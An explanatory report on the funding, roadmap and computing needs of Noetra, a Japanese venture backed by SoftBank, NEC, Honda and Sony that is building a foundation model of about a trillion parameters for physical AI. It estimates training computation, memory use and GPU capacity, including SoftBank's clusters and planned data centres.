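# Compute and funding behind Japan's trillion-parameter AI model plan

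## The plan announced in April 2026 and its present form

Noetra Corp. is a Japanese company developing a large artificial intelligence model for robots, vehicles and factories. SoftBank Corp., NEC, Honda and Sony Group led its founding in April 2026. According to press reports at the time, it aimed to build a model with roughly one trillion parameters by the end of the decade. The Japanese government funds the work through the FRONTia Project. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets the policy, and the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public research agency under the ministry, runs the programme and signs the contract. The programme covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030, which run from April 2026 to March 2031.

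The case for a domestic model starts from Japan's dependence on foreign ones. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* (13 April 2026) reports that large Japanese companies increasingly rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Alibaba, and that there is growing concern that sensitive data, such as the operating status of industrial plants, could end up on foreign servers. NEDO adds an argument about electricity in *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, its March 2026 basic plan for the programme. Japan produces little of its own energy and so needs AI that uses less power. If Japanese companies keep building on foreign models, NEDO argues, other countries' business strategies and energy conditions may determine how efficient Japanese AI can be.

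### Basic terms

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that others then adapt to narrower jobs. NEDO's *公募説明会* (2026), a set of February briefing slides for a related call for proposals on robot models, shows where METI thinks such a model would fit. In the ministry's diagram, Japanese firms currently build specialised models on top of foreign language models, using data from one industry. METI wants a domestic model to serve as the base instead. This model would be multimodal, meaning that it could handle video and measurements of heat or wear as well as text.

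Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A token is a unit of training data, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image. In a typical training run, the model predicts a token, and software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This step is repeated across an enormous number of tokens. *なぜいま30Bクラスのオープンモデルが“熱い”のか* (村田, 2026), an August article on the technology site ITmedia AI+, discusses the Japanese model LLM-jp-4, which has 33 billion parameters. One trillion is about 30 times as many.

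A GPU is a chip that performs many arithmetic operations at once. Developers train most large AI models on GPUs, and the largest need thousands working together.

Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or factory equipment. Japan already has a small working example from a different organisation. In November 2026 AIRoA (2026), an association for AI robotics, published a robot model called AIRoA-0. The association trained it on 16,151 hours of hand movements that people had recorded with a special device, without using robots. The model can sort small parts and fold towels with two arms. It succeeded 78% of the time on average across ten test tasks, while the best of four comparison models reached 27% after further training on the same data. AIRoA-0 controls robot arms directly, whereas Noetra's model is meant to be a base from which companies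 make models of that kind.

### What the April reports contained

The plan became public on 12 April 2026 through news reports that relied on unnamed sources. Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* cited "informed sources" as saying that SoftBank Corp., NEC, Sony Group and Honda had each taken more than 10% of a new company, and that several other firms were negotiating to join as minority shareholders. Engineers from SoftBank and from Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI developer, were expected to take part. The company planned to apply to a NEDO programme worth ¥1 trillion over five years. A fuller text of the dispatch, Jiji Press' *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture* (2026), adds that the company aimed first to build a high-performance model for Japanese companies in general, and ultimately to develop physical AI for controlling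 robots.

The business newspaper Nikkei reported more detail on the same day, and most English-language coverage followed it. SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026) drew on Nikkei Asia's report. The company's name translated as "Japan AI Foundation Model Development". It planned to hire about 100 AI engineers, and a senior SoftBank executive would be its president. SoftBank and NEC would develop the model. Honda would be the first to use it, in self-driving vehicles, and Sony was interested in robotics and gaming hardware.

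The reports differ on whether the other investors had already put in money. The Decoder reported that eight companies had invested in what it called a new SoftBank unit: NEC, Honda, Sony, the three largest banks, Nippon Steel and Kobe Steel. Jiji reported that the minority investors were still in talks. The difference mattered for only a few months, since all eight were on the list of participants that Noetra published in July. The word "unit" implies that SoftBank Corp. controls the company, but Jiji's report leaves this open because it gave only a lower bound for each of the four main stakes.

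Reports also differed on which SoftBank company was involved. SiliconANGLE named SoftBank Group, which invests in OpenAI, as a founder. It remarked on the contrast between leading a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025 and now anchoring a venture meant to be independent of American AI. Jiji and the founders' joint press release in July instead named SoftBank Corp., SoftBank Group's telecoms subsidiary. The contrast is therefore between a parent and its subsidiary, and SoftBank Group's commitments to OpenAI do not indicate how much SoftBank Corp. will spend on Noetra.

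### Where the trillion-parameter figure comes from

The trillion-parameter figure comes from Nikkei. The Decoder, crediting Nikkei, gave the goal as "roughly one trillion parameters by the end of the decade", and SiliconANGLE relied on Nikkei Asia, so the two articles count as one source. Jiji had its own sources but published no parameter count. The one trillion in its report is the programme's budget in yen, which is unrelated to the number of parameters.

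The official documents contain no such target. NEDO's basic plan defines success by what the model can do. By March 2029 it must recognise and reason about text, images, video and sound, and by March 2031 it must also reason about physical properties and real space. NEDO expects to use well-known benchmarks for knowledge and logical reasoning, but concedes that no established benchmark exists yet for multimodal ability. A technical committee and a governing board organised by METI will therefore revisit the goals every year. Outside experts will also hold a yearly stage-gate review, in which they test the model's performance, compare it with developments in Japan and abroad, and decide whether the project should continue.

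On those terms, Noetra could meet every published goal with a model well short of a trillion parameters, or build one of that size and still fail the review. The joint press release of July doesn't give a parameter count either, although the company had every reason to advertise a large number. None of this contradicts Nikkei's report. A trillion may well have been the founders' working figure in April, and a developer can have an internal design target that it does not write into a public contract. But the evidence for the figure is one newspaper's reporting, and the government has not published it as a condition of the funding.

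### From the call for proposals to the launch

NEDO opened its call for proposals on 24 March 2026, less than three weeks before the first reports about the new company. METI announced the result on 30 June. It had selected Noetra, with about ¥390 billion in funding for the current fiscal year, according to TechNews 科技新報's *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026).

The company had been renamed Noetra by then. NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, the official list of selected applicants, has a single entry, for Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute. It gives Noetra's former name as the Japanese original of "Japan AI Foundation Model Development". The April venture and the June contractor are therefore the same company, renamed between mid-April and the end of June.

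The selection came alongside a much broader government plan to put 10 million AI-equipped robots to work in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, as CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reported on 1 July. Noetra is to supply the homegrown model.

Full-scale research officially began on 16 July. METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, attended the launch event in Tokyo, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in support. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, said the aim was to offer the world a "third option" alongside American and Chinese AI, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Tamba had worked on large language models at SoftBank, which fits the April report that a SoftBank executive would run the company. Less than a week after the launch, he told Reuters that the venture was a last chance for Japan to matter in the coming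 wave of AI (Stan, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*, 2026).

By the time of the launch, the shareholder group had grown well beyond the companies in the April reports. Noetra and its four lead investors put the total at 44 companies and organisations in their joint press release. Stan reported 44 investors in addition to the lead four, but the release gives 44 as the total and includes those four among the 42 major participants it names. Most of the newcomers are manufacturers, including the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa. Fujitsu, Hitachi and the AI company Sakana AI are also on the list.

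Staffing also looks different from the April account, in which SiliconANGLE reported plans to hire about 100 engineers. The organisation Noetra described in July relies at the start mainly on engineers on loan from its core shareholders, AIST, Preferred Networks and other participants, though the company may still hire its own.

Development begins on computers that Japanese providers already operate. Noetra also plans to build its own facility with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, starting construction in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. Because the chips will still be American, the independence the founders seek is limited to models and data.

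### The roadmap and its status in December 2026

The July release lists three steps, and the second and third have the same deadlines as the goals NEDO set in March.

| Period | Noetra's roadmap | NEDO's goals |
|---|---|---|
| From fiscal 2026 (ends March 2027) | A reasoning model with advanced Japanese, logical reasoning and instruction following, as the core for AI agents | No separate goal, but a review every year |
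| By fiscal 2028 (ends March 2029) | An "omni-modal" model for text, images, video and audio | A model that can recognise and reason about these kinds of data, and that can generate training data for other developers' models |
| By fiscal 2030 (ends March 2031) | "Real-world Native AI" that understands space and physical properties | A model that also reasons about physical properties and real space, as a base for companies' own physical AI models |

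The first step is a fairly conventional language model. This follows the order METI set out in its February slides. The model should first reach the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies already use, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Only then would it gain more kinds of data and deeper reasoning, with robots, factories and self-driving in mind. The standard set by open models will keep rising while Noetra works.

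Fiscal 2028 is the tighter deadline. If the new facility opens on schedule in June 2028, Noetra will have it for at most ten months before the omni-modal model is due. That is enough for a training run of several months, but if construction slipped by two or three quarters, Noetra would have to finish the model mostly on other companies' machines. NEDO also requires the model to be good enough to produce synthetic data (training examples that one model generates for another), which is more than Noetra's own summary suggests. NEDO's reason for the date is that Japanese developers could start building on this interim model while Noetra spends the last two years on the final one.

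NEDO's plan requires Noetra to provide the trained weights (in practice, the model's parameters) widely to Japanese companies that develop or use models. With the weights, a company can run the model on its own machines and train it further on its own data. The plan does not require Noetra to provide them outside Japan. Noetra describes its commitment more loosely, saying it will make its models available externally and release them in stages, depending on how the research and practical use progress.

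Sources also differ on how firm the first release date is. 台灣產經新聞網 reported after the launch event that Noetra expected to release a first base model publicly during fiscal 2026. The press release commits only to building the reasoning model in phases from that year. Fiscal 2026 ends on 31 March 2027, so Noetra is not late. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a first Noetra model or of a change to the trillion-parameter target.

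## What one trillion parameters means and how much computation it takes

A trillion-parameter target determines roughly how large the finished model's file will be. The cost of training also depends on how many of those parameters the model uses for each token. This varies so much between designs that one plausible trillion-parameter model needs about forty times as much computation as another.

### Total and active parameters

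A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its size can be given as either total parameters or active parameters, the number used per token. The April press reports gave a single parameter count for the Japanese model and did not describe its design.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a well-documented example of this size. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's technical report, it has 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active ones. It handles a token in these steps:

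1. The model turns the token into a list of 7,168 numbers and passes the list through 61 layers in turn.
2. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens. Every token uses all of the attention parameters.
3. A small component, the router, scores 384 experts, which are separate blocks of parameters within the layer, and picks the eight with the highest scores.
4. The token's numbers go through those eight experts, and through one shared expert that every token uses.
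5. The layer adds up the experts' outputs and hands the result to the next layer, where another router makes a new choice.

One of the 61 layers is dense and has no router. The division of work among the experts develops as the routers and experts are trained; developers don't assign subjects to the experts.

K2's total and active parameter counts both follow from its published dimensions. Each expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, the experts contain about 1.01 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or 24 billion parameters. Attention and the other common parts supply the remaining 9 billion or so active parameters.

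Moonshot chose this design after small experiments showed that adding experts while keeping the active parameters fixed lowered error for the same computation. A model with eight times as many experts as it used at once needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach a given error as a model with 48 times as many. Extra experts also complicate the infrastructure, and the company stopped at a ratio of 48.

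### The rule for training computation

A standard approximation gives the computation for a training run:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The factor of six is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training performs per active parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the layers from the error, which takes four more. Two of these calculate how the error depends on the parameter, which determines the parameter's adjustment. The other two calculate how the error depends on the layer's input, which the earlier layers need for their own adjustments. OpenAI researchers popularised the rule in 2020 in a paper on how models improve with scale.

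The rule ignores the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, which grow with the length of the input. This omission matters little for K2's main training run, which used stretches of 4,096 tokens, but it matters a great deal for long documents and video. The Kimi Team calculated that at 128,000 tokens, doubling the number of attention heads (the units that make these comparisons) would increase the computation needed to run the model by 83%, so attention accounts for most of the computation at that length.

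The number of tokens is a separate choice. DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022 that a dense model makes the best use of a fixed computing budget at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers still use that ratio as a baseline, for example in the experiments behind *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which used 20 tokens per active parameter. For a dense model with a trillion parameters, it gives 20 trillion tokens:

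6 × 10¹² × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The dense model needs about 40 times as much computation, almost entirely because it has 31 times as many active parameters. Its token count is only 1.3 times as large.

K2's developers went far beyond 20 training tokens per active parameter, to about 475. Small models are trained on even more tokens per parameter. Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained the 8-billion-parameter version of LLM-jp-4 on about 11.7 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,500 per parameter. Extra training is a one-time cost, whereas a larger model costs more every time someone uses it.

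The table applies the rule to one token for several models. *PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 Japanese model of the same name. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a model from the South Korean government's sovereign AI project, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of open models unrelated to Kimi. The figures for Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model in the table, come from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

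| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | FLOP per training token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B (2024) | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% | 6.0 × 10¹¹ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 2.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 2.0 × 10¹¹ |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 2.0 × 10¹¹ |
| K2-Horizon, largest version compared here (2026) | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
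| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 6.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Dense trillion-parameter model (hypothetical) | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 100% | 6.0 × 10¹² |

Training PLaMo-100B took three times as much computation per token as training Kimi K2, although K2 has ten times as many parameters. Every real model in the table with more than 100 billion parameters is a mixture of experts. Noetra hasn't published a design, but a dense one would be surprising at this size, so the dense case is best read as an upper bound on the computation needed.

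Either case is hard to compare with today's strongest models because developers of closed models generally don't disclose model sizes or training computation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates model sizes from the outside, lists no official parameter counts for Anthropic's Claude models. Meta did publish a figure for Llama 3.1, a dense model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is about 13 times the K2 case and a third of the dense case. For Kimi K3, the rule gives about 10²⁵ FLOP if Moonshot used the same 15.5 trillion tokens as for K2, and proportionally more if it used more.

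### How long a training run takes

The time follows from the computation and the speed of the machines:

**training time = FLOP ÷ (number of GPUs × peak speed × utilisation)**

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never waited. In practice, GPUs wait for data from memory and from one another, and utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve.

Preferred Elements, the Preferred Networks subsidiary that built PLaMo-100B, reached a measured speed of about 540 trillion FLOP per second on each Nvidia H100. Abe and colleagues put this at 27% of the chip's peak for 8-bit numbers. The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the same speed would be 55% of that peak. The project's midterm report (Preferred Elements, 2024) gave the target as 40% of the 16-bit peak, or 400 trillion FLOP per second. A utilisation figure therefore means little unless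 the number format is known.

By the rule, training PLaMo-100B on 2 trillion tokens required 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 26,000 GPU-days (one GPU running for one day) at the measured speed. A slide by Google Cloud, which supplied the machines, dates the training to between February and May 2024. About 260 GPUs running continuously for 100 days would have been enough.

Mixture-of-experts models tend to run more slowly for their size because tokens have to travel between the GPUs that hold different experts. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to k-farruh, a technology blogger. That works out to about 330 trillion FLOP per second on each H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The table below uses 540 trillion FLOP per second for every case and also shows the K2 case at DeepSeek's slower speed.

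| Training run | FLOP | On 1,000 GPUs | On 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 26 days | 2.6 days |
| Model built like Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 65 to 107 days | 6.5 to 11 days |
| Dense trillion-parameter model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 7 years | 8.5 months |

A thousand H100-class GPUs are thus enough to train one kind of trillion-parameter model in a few months, but far too few for another. Verdict reports that Noetra's planned facility will support models of "trillion-parameter-scale", a phrase that covers both kinds.

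### Memory

A mixture of experts reduces computation but not memory use, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains using a smaller model as an example. Memory use depends on the total number of parameters because the router may select any expert at any time.

A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. They take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits, with some loss of precision. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the 16-bit version takes 25 H100s.

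Training needs several times more memory. For every parameter, the machines also store a gradient, a number that shows which way to adjust it. K2's parameters and gradients together took about 6 terabytes, which the Kimi Team spread over 256 GPUs. The optimiser, the procedure that makes the adjustments, needs memory too. The widely used Adam optimiser typically adds a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages, at 4 bytes each, which brings the total to 18 bytes per parameter, or 18 terabytes for a trillion parameters. Moonshot used a different optimiser, Muon, which needs only one running average.

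The GPUs must also hold the intermediate results of each layer until the backward pass uses them. K2's intermediate results didn't fit, so Moonshot's engineers recalculated some when needed, compressed others to 8 bits, and moved the rest to the host computers' ordinary memory. Their software ran on multiples of 32 machines with eight GPUs each, so it needed at least 256 GPUs. A developer with fewer machines would lack the memory to train a trillion-parameter model, however much time it had.

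### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers one successful run. Developers also run many experiments to choose a design, although these can be small. The largest runs in one of Moonshot's published series, on attention heads, used 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/3,400 of the computation in K2's final run. Failures at full scale are much more expensive. Shuji Suzuki, who led the training of PLaMo-100B, said in GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025) that the team had only one opportunity to train the model during the project. The run was stable, but the team never learned whether the two techniques it had added for stability were the reason, because finding out would have taken a second run of the same size. Maintenance and faults at Google Cloud also interrupted the training, and a saved copy of the model was corrupted over the May holidays.

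Reinforcement learning comes after the main run. The model attempts problems, a checker or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another 6, so each token takes at least 8, compared with 6 in the main run. The model also generates tokens one at a time, which leaves much of a GPU's speed unused. For software problems, Moonshot built a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once. Noetra will need something similar early on, because the first step on its roadmap is a reasoning model.

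Video can greatly increase the number of tokens. If a model turns each frame into 256 tokens, an hour of video becomes about 0.9 million tokens at one frame per second and about 28 million at 30 frames per second. A million hours at the higher rate would be 28 trillion tokens, more than all of K2's training data. The higher frame rate multiplies the computation by 30, and long videos also increase the attention computation, which the rule doesn't include.

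Generating synthetic data takes computation beyond that used for training. For their next model, the PLaMo engineers used PLaMo-100B and other in-house models to create about 100 billion tokens of high-quality text. If PLaMo-100B had written all of it in one pass, it would have used 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 2% of the computation used to train it. The real share would be higher after counting the bad text that the engineers discarded.

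Running the finished model can take more computation than training it. Processing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, compared with 6 in training, so use matches the training run once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model like K2, that is about 46 trillion tokens.

### Japan's earlier trillion-parameter project

Preferred Networks, which is lending engineers to Noetra, has worked on a model of this size before with government support. In February 2024 it announced that Preferred Elements would develop a 100-billion-parameter multimodal model and test the pre-training (the main training run) of a trillion-parameter language model (Preferred Networks' *PFE to Develop 100B Multimodal Foundation Model* (2024)). The computing resources came through GENIAC, a METI and NEDO programme for generative AI developers.

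The 100-billion-parameter half produced PLaMo-100B, which trained on 1.3 trillion tokens of English, including program code, and 0.7 trillion of Japanese. On Jaster, a collection of Japanese language tests, it averaged 0.738 without worked examples, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 0.722. It was well behind GPT-4 in mathematics, scoring 0.78 against 0.97, and on the coding part of a Japanese conversation test, scoring 4.95 out of 10 against 9.10.

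The trillion-parameter half was much more modest. Preferred Elements planned a mixture of experts, according to slides by its chief executive (Okanohara, 2024). It scheduled about one month, from mid-July to 15 August 2024, to establish the method, optimise the software and check performance. If the team had the same 260 or so GPUs as before, a month would have provided about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth of what K2 took.

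NEDO's project summary, *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*, lists trained weights for the 100-billion-parameter model but only know-how for the trillion-parameter one, and it gives no test results for the larger model. Okanohara told GENIAC that the company had established a technological foundation for competitive models "with 100B/1T parameters". The project therefore gave Japanese engineers practice with the software for training at this scale, but there is no public sign that they finished a trillion-parameter model.

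In the next round of GENIAC, Preferred Networks turned to smaller models, aiming to beat its 100-billion-parameter model in Japanese at less than a tenth of the computing cost and power. It planned to combine a 30-billion-parameter model with a mixture of experts that had 8 billion active parameters. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model passed the original targets during training, and the company agreed with NEDO to drop the mixture of experts.

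### Why a robot needs a smaller model

A robot has to react within a fraction of a second, using a computer it can carry and power. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs half a terabyte of memory. It would also be slow, because the computer must read all the active parameters from memory for every token it produces, about 16 gigabytes for a model like K2 at 4 bits. An onboard computer that reads 250 gigabytes per second would need 65 milliseconds per token, and one movement may take several tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 16 milliseconds per token and fit in 4 gigabytes.

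The robot could instead send its camera images to a data centre. That works for slow decisions, such as planning the order of tasks, but a network delay or lost connection during a movement is dangerous. Sending the images would also take factory data off the premises.

The large model is therefore mainly useful for making smaller ones. Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one way to do this. The engineers pruned a 31-billion-parameter model, removing the less important parameters until 8 billion remained. They then retrained the small model to imitate the large one, which is called distillation. For each token, the small model learned the probabilities that the large one gave to its 128 most likely next tokens, out of a vocabulary of 100,000. These probabilities carry more information than the single correct token in ordinary training data.

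NEDO's basic plan also expects Noetra's model to serve as a base for what the agency calls high-efficiency models. Earlier projects for the physical world indicate the possible sizes of such models. NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発*, a collection of project sheets, includes Woven by Toyota's model for understanding city video, which has about 7 billion parameters, and the start-up Turing's self-driving model, which has more than 30 billion.

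### Parameters as a measure of quality

Comparing the PLaMo models is a good way to check whether more parameters mean a better model, because one company built them a year apart and ran the same tests on them. The table also includes Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Higher scores are better.

| Test | PLaMo-100B | PLaMo 2.1 8B | PLaMo 2 31B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
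| General knowledge, in Japanese (JMMLU) | 0.575 | 0.635 | 0.672 | 0.714 |
| General knowledge, in English (MMLU) | 0.603 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.765 |
| Programming, in Japanese (JHumanEval) | 0.268 | 0.372 | 0.488 | 0.604 |
| Japanese writing (pfgen-bench) | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.817 | 0.560 |

PLaMo 2.1 8B has a twelfth of PLaMo-100B's parameters but beat it on three of the four tests and came close on the other. The engineers credit better training data for its knowledge scores. Qwen3-8B beat even the 31-billion-parameter PLaMo on everything except Japanese writing, where it came last by a wide margin. Local data gave a clear advantage in the language itself, which is encouraging for a Japanese developer, but the foreign model did better in general knowledge and programming, even when the questions were in Japanese.

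Size does help when other things are equal. PLaMo 2 31B scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter models from the same series on all four tests. Total parameters seem to matter most for remembering facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. Its estimates for four versions of Kimi, each with a trillion parameters, ranged from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. The method gets the order of magnitude right, but the twofold spread among models of equal size leaves a large role for training.

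Newer open models also show a mixed relationship between size and performance. K2-Horizon's 375-billion-parameter version was compared with four open models of 428 to 975 billion parameters. It ranked first on two benchmarks and second on eight more, but did less well at web browsing. Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026 and came close to the best closed models of the time. On one test of office work, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks it second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If Noetra delivers a trillion-parameter model by its final deadline of March 2031, it will match a size that Moonshot reached more than five years earlier.

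## The data centres and GPUs SoftBank already has in Japan

SoftBank Corp. already runs enough GPUs in Japan to train a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in under two weeks, though a dense model of that size would occupy its best cluster for more than a year. Noetra plans to use computers run by Japan-based providers until its own facility opens in June 2028. In Noetra's July announcement, SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, promised to support it with "AI infrastructure and other resources", but no amount is given.

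### GPUs in operation

In July 2025 SoftBank's fleet passed 10,000 GPUs, with a combined peak speed of 13.7 exaflops (13.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), according to SoftBank (2025). That December, SoftBank started a separate liquid-cooled system with 1,224 Nvidia GB200 GPUs (SoftBank, 2025). The table shows how the fleet grew. The Hopper figures come from SoftBank (2024), and the last column gives each chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, from Nvidia's specifications.

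| Running since | GPUs | Exaflops added | Trillion FLOP per second per GPU | Nvidia's 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Over 2,000 Ampere | 0.7 | Up to 350 | 312 |
| October 2024 | About 4,000 Hopper | 4.0 | About 1,000 | 989 |
| July 2025 | Over 4,000 Blackwell (B200) | 9.0 | Up to 2,250 | 2,250 |
| December 2025 | 1,224 Blackwell (GB200) | About 3.1 (estimate) | 2,500 (assumed) | 2,500 |

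If the oldest chips are still in use, the total is now more than 11,000 GPUs and about 16.8 exaflops. SoftBank designed the GB200 system to grow to more than 4,000 GPUs and 10.6 exaflops, but did not give a date for this in its December announcement. The expansion would bring the total to 24.3 exaflops, slightly below the 25.7 SoftBank was aiming for in October 2024.

The B200 cluster, which SoftBank calls CHIE-4, is the most useful part for Noetra. SoftBank (2025) reported that the cluster ranked first in Japan and fifth in the world in November 2025 on HPL-MxP, a benchmark for AI computing speed. The ranking covers only machines whose owners enter them, and it omits many large private clusters. In the same month, SoftBank's management told analysts that its roughly 10,000 GPUs were still a small number by American standards (*Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q2 FY2025*, 2025).

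The state has already backed this equipment through METI, which certified the construction of the computing platform as a "Cloud Program" under the Economic Security Promotion Act, meant to secure supplies of important goods and services. Certification makes a company eligible for subsidies, but SoftBank's two announcements in 2025 don't mention an amount. They describe the purpose as providing computing to "a wide range of Generative AI developers", which would include both Noetra and its competitors.

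### Which number format the 13.7 exaflops assumes

The Hopper and Blackwell chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high again for calculations that skip zeros in a fixed pattern, which ordinary training doesn't do. A headline figure in exaflops could therefore be two or four times the speed available to a 16-bit training run.

SoftBank's 13.7 exaflops figure is not inflated in this way. The speeds it uses per GPU match Nvidia's plain 16-bit peaks for all three generations included. The planned GB200 total is also consistent with the 16-bit peak, since 10.6 exaflops at 2,500 trillion operations per second per GPU comes to 4,240 GPUs, and SoftBank plans "more than 4,000". The 13.7 exaflops can therefore be used directly in the training-time formula. If it were an 8-bit figure, a 16-bit run would take twice as long as the formula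 gives.

The calculations below assume 35% utilisation. By the same 16-bit measure, DeepSeek-V3's training reached about 33% and PLaMo-100B's about 55%, so 35% is reasonable for a mixture-of-experts model and cautious for a dense model.

### How long the two training runs would take

At 35% utilisation, 13.7 exaflops provides 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, the K2 case (3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP) takes about a week and the dense case (1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) takes nine and a half months.

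| Machines | Peak exaflops | Model built like Kimi K2 | Dense trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs in the July 2025 total | 13.7 | 7 days | 9.5 months |
| B200 cluster alone | 9.0 | 11 days | 14.5 months |
| GB200 system as first installed | 3.1 | 33 days | 3.5 years |
| GB200 system at its planned size | 10.6 | 9 days | 12 months |

The first row is a theoretical maximum, because it treats three generations of chips as one machine. In a standard training run, the GPUs work on different examples and combine their results before the next step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. An Ampere GPU is about a seventh as fast as a B200. If the work were split equally, all 10,000 GPUs would manage only about 3 exaflops, a third of what the B200s can do alone. Engineers can give slower chips less work, but it is simpler to use the B200 cluster for the main run and the older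 chips for small experiments, data preparation and testing.

Each rack in the GB200 system connects 72 GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips, an advantage the table doesn't show. A mixture-of-experts model that keeps most of the traffic between its experts inside a rack may therefore reach higher utilisation.

Noetra is unlikely to get a whole cluster to itself. The K2 case would take about 45 days on a quarter of the B200 cluster, about 1,000 GPUs, and nearly four months on a tenth. Either is workable for the reasoning model that comes first on Noetra's roadmap. Training on video would also be feasible if Noetra had enough of the cluster. A million hours of video at 30 frames per second comes to 28 trillion tokens. Training a model with K2's number of active parameters on those tokens would take the full B200 cluster about 20 days, plus the extra attention computation for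 long videos.

Training a dense model would take 14.5 months of uninterrupted use, leaving only 3.5 of the 18 months between December 2026 and June 2028 for experiments, faults or a second attempt. It would also shut out every other user. If Noetra wants a trillion-parameter model before its own facility opens, it will almost certainly have to build a mixture of experts.

### The data centres at Tomakomai and Sakai

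SoftBank is building two much larger sites. Neither had a confirmed opening as of early December 2026, and the plans for both have changed since SoftBank announced them.

| Site | Power planned | Current opening target | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomakomai, Hokkaido | 50 MW at first, over 300 MW eventually | Fiscal 2026 (by March 2027) | ¥65 billion |
| Sakai, Osaka | 140 MW | Fiscal 2027 (by March 2028) | About ¥100 billion for the site |

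SoftBank's *Delivering Next-generation Social Infrastructure to Support a Society that Coexists with AI* gives the opening targets and the company's goals for the current fiscal year.

Tomakomai is the better prospect for Noetra. SoftBank and its subsidiary IDC Frontier are building a data centre there on a 700,000-square-metre site, partly to move data centres away from Tokyo and Osaka, according to SoftBank (2025). Construction began in April 2025. The cost figure is from w.media's *SoftBank breaks ground for AI data center in Hokkaido* (2025). If the first phase opens by March 2027, it will be available for about 15 months before Noetra has its own machines.

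SoftBank expects 140 MW at Sakai to support 110 exaflops, or nearly 0.8 exaflops per megawatt. At that ratio, the 50 MW first phase at Tomakomai could house roughly 39 exaflops, more than twice SoftBank's present fleet. Training the dense model there would take a little over three months, making feasible an option that the existing clusters all but rule out. But the power supply only sets the maximum number of chips the site can run, and SoftBank may install them gradually.

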